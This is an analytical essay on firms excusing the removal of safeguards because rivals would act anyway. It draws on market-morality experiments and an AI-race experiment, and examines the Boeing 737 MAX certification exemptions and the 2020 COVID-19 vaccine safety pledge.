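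In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) put people in groups of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned money for one buyer and one seller, and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF that would have paid for four doses of measles vaccine. The first trades in a round earned the traders more than €1.50. The gains then shrank, until the last trades left the buyer and seller 20 cents to share.

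The researchers ran three versions of the market, with 100 people in each. In SINGLE, each person could trade once, so a group could make five trades. In MULTI, each person could trade three times, so a group could make fifteen. FULL also allowed fifteen trades, but any one person could take part in all of them. Someone who refused to trade in SINGLE or MULTI lowered the number of trades the group could make, because nobody else could use that person's allowance. In FULL, refusing saved no donations if the others were willing to keep trading.

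| Market | Can one person's refusal limit the harm? | Share of possible trades made | Share of people who attempted the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | Yes | 75.5% | 16% |
| MULTI | Yes | 78.3% | 32% |
| FULL | No | 99% | 83% |

In the last three trades of a round in FULL, the traders earned 60 cents in total and destroyed €4.50 of donations. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

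Participants traded, but not because they had come to think it was fine. Ziegler and colleagues asked them how other people in their session would judge someone who earned €1 by cancelling a donation. The average answer was close to "somewhat socially inappropriate" after all three markets and did not differ significantly between them. People did judge the act less harshly in a market than in a decision made alone. One participant wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow".

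People who use the excuse may sincerely wish that nobody would do the harm. Participants deciding alone wanted €1.42 on average to cancel a donation, so many of them had reason to welcome a rule against the 20-cent trades. That would make their situation a genuine dilemma, although the experiment never offered them such a rule. They were also right that others would trade if they didn't, but the others were willing partly because they reasoned the same way, which pushed the substitution rate close to one.

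### Replacement or the least scrupulous traders

Another possible explanation for the results in FULL is what Ziegler and colleagues call market selection. When anyone can trade without limit, a few people who don't care about vaccines can make all the trades, whatever everyone else thinks.

Most people attempted the last trades, which would not have happened if selection explained the results. The rate was 72% among those who put an above-median value on the donations and 94% among those below the median. The researchers also ran FULL with groups drawn only from the middle half of the range, and told participants so. These groups made 99.8% of the possible trades, even though they contained nobody unusually callous.

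To test the excuse directly, the researchers changed how many others participants expected to try to trade. Before the thirteenth trade, they showed some participants figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and others figures from a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 other people to try to trade, and the second about 3.6. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% of the first group and 44% of the second tried to trade.

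These experiments are good evidence that expecting others to act makes people more willing to act, but some of the effect could come from a wish to do what everyone else is doing. In a version of MULTI, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to trade for each additional trader they expected to be active. In FULL, they were about 7 points more likely. If the excuse that someone else will do it were the only reason for these increases, the gap between them would probably be wider, because refusing to trade in MULTI still does some good.

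Ziegler and colleagues conclude that removing the worst firm from a market may achieve little if others can take its place. They doubt, for example, that dissolving Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, will solve the opioid crisis. They would rather limit how much each firm can sell, so that a firm's restraint makes a difference again. A market-wide quota with tradable permits could have the opposite effect, because a firm that declines to buy a permit leaves it for someone else.

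### Whether markets lower standards by themselves

An earlier and better-known experiment seemed to show that markets erode morals even without the replacement excuse. Falk and Szech (2013) offered people €10 if they would let the experimenters kill a mouse, and 46% accepted. They then had pairs of people bargain over how to split €20, with a mouse to be killed if they reached a deal. In these markets, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

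But the people who decided alone had one chance to take the money, and the sellers had ten. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran both settings once and ten times, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. These are the shares of people who were willing at least once to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

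| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces the original gap, but only because people in the market had ten chances to give in instead of one.

The dispute is unresolved, because Ziegler and colleagues also gave both settings the same number of rounds and still found a gap. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone cancelled a donation at least once for no more than it was worth, compared with 89% in SINGLE. The much larger effect of FULL on the 20-cent trades doesn't depend on who is right, because all three markets ran for four rounds.

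Dewatripont and Tirole's theoretical result that competition need not crowd out concern for consequences applies where a scrupulous firm can cut its price to go on selling a safer product. Traders in FULL had no safer product to sell, because every trade cancelled the same donation, so a scrupulous trader could only refuse to trade. The results from FULL therefore don't refute the theoretical result.

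### When a social norm limits the excuse

In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the act. In the version published in 2023, they wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

This is hard to reconcile with FULL, where people broke a norm they recognised. "Somewhat inappropriate" may be too mild a judgement to stop anyone, or people may stop following a norm when they watch others break it round after round. Either would be a problem for a new safeguard, because an industry may not yet agree that going without it is wrong.

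### Convenient beliefs about other people

The excuse can also work on people who only read it. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked about 2,400 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. They then carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants. Those who had chosen the cheaper product received the difference in price, and the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions for the others.

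Some participants first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they didn't. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read nothing. The effect was similar but less certain for cotton T-shirts, and not significant for apples from New Zealand. Reading that the seat might stay empty raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, while neutral facts about the tickets had no significant effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that an appeal to waste can persuade more people than an appeal to what others will do, and a company that has already built a product can make both appeals.

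The statements also changed what people believed about others. Those who read that someone else might take the seat raised their estimate of how many participants would choose the flight by 3.7 points, and those who read that it might stay empty raised theirs by 6 points. Danzer and Holzmann had expected the second statement to lower the estimate. They suggest that people may have adjusted their beliefs to make a selfish choice seem more acceptable. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella and colleagues (2015) similarly describe people avoiding altruism by distorting their beliefs about how altruistic others are. A more innocent explanation is that people who had just chosen the flight assumed that others were like them.

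Ziegler and colleagues looked for self-serving beliefs and found little sign of them. Forty-one spectators, who earned nothing from the trades, followed the same screens as the traders and predicted how many people would trade next. The traders' predictions were slightly but not significantly higher. But people who had been through MULTI or FULL then overestimated how selfish their peers would be when deciding alone.

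Arden could make the same mistake about Brock. If Brock ships untested batteries, Arden is right to expect it to keep doing so, but would be wrong to conclude from this alone that Brock doesn't care about fires and would oppose a compulsory test.

### A race between two companies

Unlike the traders in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) were trying to beat each other. Pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got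 50 points each.

A player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost faced no setback.

In each round, each player also got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, because a player gets more by being unsafe whatever the other does, and both get more when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

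The final risk can change the players' incentives. Let *m* be the maximum risk. Two players who are always safe tie, and each can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. Two who are always unsafe also tie, and each can expect (1 − *m*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *m*) points, so mutual safety is better only if *m* is more than 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. If one player is always unsafe and the other is always safe, the unsafe player can expect (1 − *m*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *m*) points, and the safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

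| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not in the experiment) | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

These labels apply only if players never switch between safe and unsafe choices. A player who is always safe is easy to exploit, because a rival can be unsafe once, copy that player from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk.

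Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analyses cover 338. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered predictions that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later.

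Their findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which they turned to after these predictions failed and which are more likely to pick up chance patterns. The clearest finding is that people tended to follow their opponents. In one model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round. The effect was significant in all four main models that included it, but narrowly missed significance in a different kind of model.

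The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, those who were behind were more likely to be unsafe next, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two models used to test it. By contrast, when players had just been unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to be unsafe again.

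Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The risk also fell on the player who took it, whereas Arden's fire test protects the tenants above the bicycle shop. But if companies follow each other as these players did, relaxing a safeguard could lead rivals to relax further, contrary to the argument's premise.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models used a narrower range of strategies than people did. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.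 These exploratory results give little reason to substitute language models for people in such experiments.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The traders in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* were 21 years old on average and had 14 seconds for each move. A company's directors have weeks to decide, legal advice and much more money at stake. They also answer to shareholders, who may want the safeguard gone, and to courts, which may later read the minutes. It is hard to say whether these differences make the excuse more or less tempting. Sharing a decision among several people doesn't clearly weaken the excuse's influence. The paper cites one study in which the excuse affected committees' decisions, and another, on voting, with mixed results.

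Experimenters also decide facts that a regulator has to find out. In FULL, anyone could replace anyone else immediately, and the replacement did the same harm. Brock can take all of Arden's customers only if it has the factory space, cells and staff to make that many more batteries. If it doesn't, Arden is closer to a trader in MULTI, whose refusal does some good. A regulator who hears that Brock will take over the business should therefore ask how much Brock could produce, and how soon.

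The experiments are more useful for judging how much weight to give a company's sincerity. In FULL, people who disapproved of the trades made them anyway, and they were right about what the others would do. An executive who is visibly unhappy about dropping a safeguard may be entirely honest, but a regulator can't learn from that honesty whether Brock's batteries are more dangerous or whether a common rule would work. None of these experiments put anyone in the regulator's position, so they don't show how well people can tell an honest use of the excuse from a pretext.

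## Aerospace: the Boeing 737 MAX and its exemptions

Unlike experiments, a company's private emails can show why it gave up a particular safeguard. Boeing's emails became public after two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board died, and regulators grounded the model for 20 months.

Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry to match a plane from its European rival, Airbus. The company also asked regulators, and later Congress, to excuse the MAX from safety rules. The fullest account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution, but the report quotes Boeing's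 emails and presentations at length.

### The order that changed Boeing's mind

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a new small plane towards the end of the decade. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, the MAX, and five airlines had committed to buying 496 new planes.

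This is unusually good evidence of lost ground. American ordered 260 Airbus jets that July, and it pledged to take 100 MAXs only after Boeing had changed its plans. Boeing also had a financial reason to update an old design instead of starting afresh. An industry analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion.

But updating an old plane doesn't necessarily remove a safeguard. Experts disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a completely new design would have made it safer. Those interviewed by a special committee of the Department of Transportation thought it would not, but a Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". Pressure from Airbus explains why Boeing wanted an efficient plane quickly, but it alone doesn't justify giving pilots less training or fewer warnings.

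### A plane that needed no simulator training

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of a plane. Boeing made it a ground rule that pilots of the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), would need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX. Level B training is a computer-based course with no simulator time.

In December 2011, Boeing promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the earlier 737 interchangeably. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, including payments for 115 planes on which Southwest held only options. Simulator training would also have been slow to arrange. As late as January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American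 Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots.

The new engines made the goal harder to reach. They were so large that Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, meaning that the wings were meeting the air too steeply. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

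Boeing's staff saw early that MCAS could threaten the training goal. In 2013 one of them warned that emphasizing its novelty might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim, and to keep using the name MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan.

Boeing also had a warning. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

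In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the plane and asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' operating manual. The FAA group that set training requirements already doubted Boeing's plan, and in 2015 had listed six systems that might require more training, but MCAS was not one of them. The group provisionally approved Level B in August 2016 and learned of MCAS's extra power only after the Lion Air crash.

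### Whether Airbus lacked the same safeguards

The 737 MAX lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems, including Airbus's equivalent, had been common in newly certified airliners since 1982, so the premise that rivals lacked this safeguard is false.

Boeing also rejected synthetic airspeed for the MAX, although its 787 already had it. The system estimates a plane's speed from other data when the usual instruments fail, and it can help pilots notice a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Managers turned it down because of its cost and because, as a technical pilot wrote in 2013, it "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". The training reason concerned Boeing's sales promise and would have applied whatever Airbus had installed.

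Simulator training is harder to compare. Even if pilots could move from an older A320 to the A320neo without simulator training, that would not show that Airbus had dropped a safeguard, because the training pilots need depends on how much their plane has changed, and MCAS was a change that Boeing made. An airline whose pilots all flew 737s would have had to retrain them thoroughly to fly any Airbus. For that airline, a few hours in a MAX simulator would have reduced Boeing's advantage but not removed it. Airbus was a greater threat at an airline that flew both makes.

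Boeing was therefore competing mainly on price and delivery, and it had increased its own potential losses by signing the Southwest contract. It even discouraged airlines that wanted more training. In March 2017 Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote of simulator requirements that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and that the company would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. In June he heard that Lion Air might need a simulator for its MAX pilots, and told a colleague that he was scrambling to undo this. An airline that asks for a safeguard is unlikely to switch manufacturers because Boeing provides it. Boeing may have feared that other airlines would ask for the same safeguard, but in that case the threat to its sales came from its own customers' safety concerns.

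Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that the goal was safety, because a pilot might fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon and would be safer if the two looked and handled alike. This is a fair argument for similar cockpits, but it does little to justify hiding the software that made the planes handle alike, since the pilot would need to know what to do when it failed.

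Other premises of the argument are also weak. Boeing had cheap alternatives to a full simulator course, such as describing MCAS in the manual or connecting it to the second sensor, which the plane already carried. After the crashes, it redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly. The public-interest version of the argument fails because there is no evidence that passengers would have been in more danger on an A320neo. The premise that Boeing's relaxing would not lead rivals to relax further may hold, since Airbus had nothing to gain by copying Boeing's silence about MCAS.

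Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, said he had never really worried that the plane would need more than Level B training. If he and his colleagues thought MCAS was harmless, they made an honest mistake. But the plan to describe MCAS differently to outsiders was deliberate, and nothing Airbus did required it.

### Pressure after the orders were won

Managers hung countdown clocks in the MAX programme's conference room to keep staff on schedule for milestones such as the first flight. The rush continued after the plane entered service. At its peak, Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, built 52 planes a month, and suppliers could not keep up. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned the general manager of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making the planes less safe. Pierson recalled that when he told the manager in a meeting that the military would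 pause production in such conditions, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

By then Boeing had won the customers it had been afraid of losing. It had nearly 4,700 orders by October 2018, and a credit-rating agency estimated that it earned $12 million to $15 million on each plane. At 52 planes a month, a month's pause would have held up $624 million to $780 million of profit, most of which Boeing would have earned later unless airlines cancelled. Competition from Airbus was a much weaker reason for haste in 2018 than in 2011. It is also unclear how much harm the haste did, partly because the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash.

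### The cockpit-alerting rule

Federal rules require a cockpit to alert pilots through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound, and to suppress alerts that would only distract them. An updated plane must normally meet the latest version of such rules. The FAA can make an exception if the manufacturer shows that complying would be impractical.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained a June 2012 Boeing presentation on how to win this exception for the MAX. The plan was to argue that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the presenter wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". Boeing eventually estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, and the FAA granted the exception in 2014.

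That estimate needed careful checking because it was as much as the analyst's figure for an entirely new airliner and over three times the figure for the whole MAX programme. It may have included airlines' retraining costs, but in that case the FAA would have needed a breakdown. The decision mattered because some experts think a modern alerting system would have reduced the pilots' confusion on the two flights that crashed.

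After the crashes, Congress tried to close this gap. A law passed in December 2020 barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving any airliner without modern alerting. The FAA had already approved the MAX 8 and MAX 9, but not the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In 2022 Boeing warned that it might cancel both unless Congress relaxed the requirement.

Congress did so that December but attached a condition, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* recounts. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the amended law. The alerting rule now covers only designs that manufacturers submitted for approval on or after 27 December 2020, which leaves out the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In exchange, every MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut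 off stall and overspeed warnings. New planes must have both starting one year after the FAA approves the MAX 10, and planes already in service must have them starting three years after the approval. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

The best argument for this bargain is that it could make more planes safer than the original deadline would have. The deadline would have given modern alerting to two new models and left every MAX 8 and MAX 9 unchanged. The added equipment goes into all of these planes and addresses the fault that set off both crashes. According to Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*, the enhanced system detects a faulty sensor, blocks its readings from other systems or substitutes a default value, and tells the pilots which sensor has failed. The waiver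 also spared pilots from switching between two kinds of cockpit within the MAX family.

The Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' pilots, opposed the waiver because it wanted modern alerting to help crews when several systems fail at once. The added equipment deals mainly with one kind of failure, and the next emergency may have a different cause. Families of the crash victims also objected. Congress was setting aside a reform prompted by their relatives' deaths, and it did so in a year-end spending bill without hearings. Independent engineers could have used hearings to question Boeing's costs and the danger of mixed cockpits.

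Boeing used the need for a common cockpit with the NG as a reason to keep the old alerting on the MAX, and commonality with the MAX 8 and MAX 9 then became a reason to keep it on the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Each exception strengthens the case for the next, even if no rival relaxes anything in response.

The MAX 10 now accounts for more than 30% of Boeing's outstanding MAX orders, and if Boeing had cancelled the model, many of those customers would probably have turned to Airbus. But Airbus already had the equivalent of the missing safeguard, so they would not have moved to a manufacturer with worse alerting. Congress also showed that a milder remedy than a plain waiver was available. Boeing's warning therefore supports, at most, the self-interested version of the argument.

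The threat to cancel may also have been exaggerated. Boeing didn't cancel either model during almost four more years of delay. That doesn't prove it would have paid for a new alerting system, because waiting for approval costs less than redesigning a cockpit and retraining pilots. But the delay was about twice as long as the law originally allowed, and Boeing might have made good use of an extension that lasted only until a compliant design was ready.

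### An exemption that Boeing did without

The system that keeps ice off the MAX's engines also had a defect. It could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX 7 anyway while it worked on a permanent repair. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

Boeing's best argument was that the MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already flying with the same defect, and that their pilots had instructions to limit how long they used the heating. A few more planes would have added little to the total danger. But the instructions relied on busy pilots remembering to turn the heating off, and Boeing had already been wrong about how pilots would respond to MCAS. The request also had little to do with Airbus. The defect was Boeing's own, and Boeing wanted to deliver planes sooner.

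Without the exemption, Boeing had to redesign the system. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, about two and a half years after the withdrawal. AirInsight, a trade publication, estimated in June 2026 that 25 finished MAX 7s worth about $1.4 billion were idle. It put the combined financing and storage costs for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 at about $99 million a year. At that rate, two and a half years would cost about $250 million.

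Only part of this cost came from giving up the exemption. The FAA also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, so the MAX 7 might have been late anyway. Half of the idle planes were more than 1,222 days old, so they had been waiting since about February 2023, almost a year before Boeing withdrew its request. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the redesign, any compensation to airlines and any lost sales.

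Boeing does not seem to have lost its main customer for the MAX 7 because of the delay. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, Southwest was preparing to receive its first MAX 7s when the approval came, and Boeing had assembled about 30 of them. A delay that doesn't lose a firm its customers is not the kind of competitive loss that the argument requires.

The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports 1,555 orders from more than 30 customers. The deadlines for the safety equipment run from this approval, so new MAXs must have it from October 2027 and the existing fleet by October 2029. The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027, according to Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

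### What the savings cost

By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes and the grounding at nearly $19 billion. That is about 48 times what it would have owed Southwest over simulator training, and more than the $7 billion it saved by updating the 737 instead of designing a new plane. It also exceeds the $10 billion at the low end of Boeing's estimate for fully complying with the alerting rule.

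Boeing didn't know in 2011 that the planes would crash, so a fairer comparison takes account of how likely a disaster was. If a safeguard costs *C* billion dollars and lowers the probability of a $19 billion loss by *x*, it pays for itself when *x* is greater than *C*/19.

| Safeguard or choice | Cost to Boeing | Reduction in the chance of disaster needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Paying Southwest over simulator training | $0.4 billion | 2 percentage points |
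| Designing a new plane | $7 billion more | 37 percentage points |
| Full compliance with the alerting rule, by Boeing's estimate | $10 billion or more | At least 53 percentage points |

On financial grounds alone, Boeing could perhaps have defended updating the 737, and even refusing to install modern alerting if its estimate was right. Its resistance to simulator training is much harder to defend, and its silence about MCAS is harder still, because adding a page to a manual costs almost nothing. The calculations also exclude the value of the 346 lives lost, and including it would lower every threshold in the table.

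Simulator training would have helped only if it had covered an MCAS failure, and Boeing, which was playing down MCAS, might not have included that scenario. Ethiopian Airlines owned a MAX simulator, but the captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on it. The Southwest payment is only part of what training would have cost Boeing, since it had also promised to cover some of that airline's training expenses, and other customers might have wanted compensation too.

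In January 2020, Boeing ended up recommending simulator training for all MAX pilots before the plane returned to service. By then, the airlines that Boeing had wanted to spare this expense had lost far more from the grounding. It reportedly cost Southwest $67,000 a day for each of its 34 MAXs, or about $2.3 million a day in all. At that rate, Southwest's losses took less than six months to exceed the total that Boeing would have owed it under the contract. Boeing's investors also suffered, and some sued its directors.

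## Pharmaceuticals: COVID-19 vaccines and the pressure of review speed

In September 2020, nine drug companies racing to sell a COVID-19 vaccine jointly promised that each would still wait for a large trial to show that its vaccine was safe and worked before asking for approval. China and Russia had already authorised vaccines without waiting for such trials, and many Americans feared that the White House would force one through before the November election.

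Companies normally test a new medicine on people in three stages. In Phase 1 they look for dangerous side effects in a few dozen volunteers, in Phase 2 they try out doses on a few hundred, and in Phase 3 they compare the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment in thousands. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell it. In an emergency the FDA can issue a temporary authorisation on less evidence than a full licence requires.

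| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | China lets its armed forces use a vaccine made by CanSino |
| 22 July | China starts emergency vaccination of workers at high risk |
| 11 August | Russia registers Sputnik V after trials on 76 people |
| 8 September | Nine manufacturers sign their pledge |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its guidance on emergency authorisation |
| 3 November | US presidential election |
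| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| 20 November | Pfizer and BioNTech apply to the FDA |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it |

### The pledge and the guidance

The signers were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, quotes their promise to apply only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study". The companies hoped to strengthen public confidence and counter fears of political pressure, according to MPR News' *9 drugmakers sign safety pledge in rush to develop coronavirus vaccine* (2020).

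The companies' pledge was loose because it set no minimum follow-up time, appointed nobody to check on them and included no penalty for breaking it. It also required little extra of them as long as the FDA kept its standards, since the agency had been asking for Phase 3 evidence since June. The pledge mattered more if the FDA lowered them, because a White House that pushed the agency into accepting weak evidence would, in practice, still have had to find a company willing to submit it.

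The FDA supplied the missing detail on 6 October, after several weeks of delay that Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) attributes to opposition within the administration. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) recounts that the agency had disclosed some of its advice a few hours earlier, in briefing papers for a public meeting. In the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), it asked companies for:

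- an estimate that the vaccine prevented at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, which means that researchers had watched at least half the participants for that long
- data on serious side effects in well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least one month
- enough severe cases of COVID-19, generally five or more in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse

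None of this was legally binding, but no company could sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's authorisation, and the agency warned that it did not expect to grant it without the safety data. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* pointed out that the two-month wait probably ruled out a vaccine before the election.

### Why nine rivals could keep the promise

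A company that broke the pledge would have gained almost nothing, because the FDA would have seen the missing data as soon as the company applied and could have rejected the application. The pledge had no monitoring or penalty of its own, so the FDA provided both.

Coming second was also less of a disadvantage than it is in most markets. The US government had ordered doses from several companies before anyone knew whose vaccine worked, and for months the manufacturers couldn't make enough to meet demand.

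The companies also had a shared reputation to protect. Healthy people can refuse a vaccine, so manufacturers need their trust to sell it. Krause and Gruber (2020) argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in an emergency vaccine would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up. If one hurried vaccine had injured people, many would have refused the others too, and the company responsible would have borne only part of the loss. Under FDA oversight, the payoffs were close to those of an assurance game, where each firm does best to keep the safeguard if the others do.

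This makes it hard to say that the pledge itself had much effect. Every vaccine the FDA later authorised had been through a Phase 3 trial, but the FDA would have required that anyway. The companies' support for a clear common standard is better evidence of their sincerity, because a firm looking for an excuse to hurry would have preferred a vague one.

Russia is a rough comparison. It approved a vaccine four months before the United States did, and the developers later reported that it worked well. Yet by the summer of 2021 Russia had vaccinated a much smaller share of its population. The early approval may have put people off, but Russians already had reasons to distrust their officials, and production problems also slowed the campaign.

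### What the wait cost

Pfizer began its Phase 3 trial in late July and had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September, according to Roll Call. It announced its first result on 9 November and applied to the FDA on 20 November, once it had two months of safety data. If Pfizer would otherwise have applied on the day of the result, the follow-up requirement delayed its application by 11 days.

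The requirement may have caused a longer delay. Pfizer had earlier expected results in late October, but it had less reason to look for an early result once one could no longer lead to an early authorisation. On that reckoning, the delay was three or four weeks. The FDA's review took another 21 days, nine more than Britain's regulator needed after the same date.

In early December COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. Suppose that a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths in a group that is losing 1,000 people a day, and that waiting delays everyone's protection by *t* days. The wait then leads to 900*t* preventable deaths, or 9,900 for 11 days and 25,200 for four weeks. These figures are illustrative. The real number could be lower, since manufacturers kept making doses during the wait and clinics could use the stockpile to catch up, but it was certainly not zero. The Mercatus Center,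 a research group that favours lighter regulation, argues more generally that strict standards can deprive patients of useful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones.

The extra weeks gave the FDA a chance to see side effects that start late and to check whether protection outlasted the body's first response to the vaccine. They could do little to reveal very rare side effects, because detecting those requires more participants. Among 22,000 vaccinated people, a reaction that affects one person in 100,000 has only about a 20% chance of appearing at all.

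Waiting also protected public trust, which could matter more than the side effects. If a vaccination campaign would save 200,000 lives, and a hurried authorisation deterred 5% of those people from getting vaccinated, about as many lives would be lost as in an 11-day wait. At 13%, the loss would match that of a four-week wait. Nobody knows how many people would have refused a vaccine that the FDA authorised in October. But the press was reporting that the White House had blocked the agency's standards weeks before an election, so 5% does not seem far-fetched.

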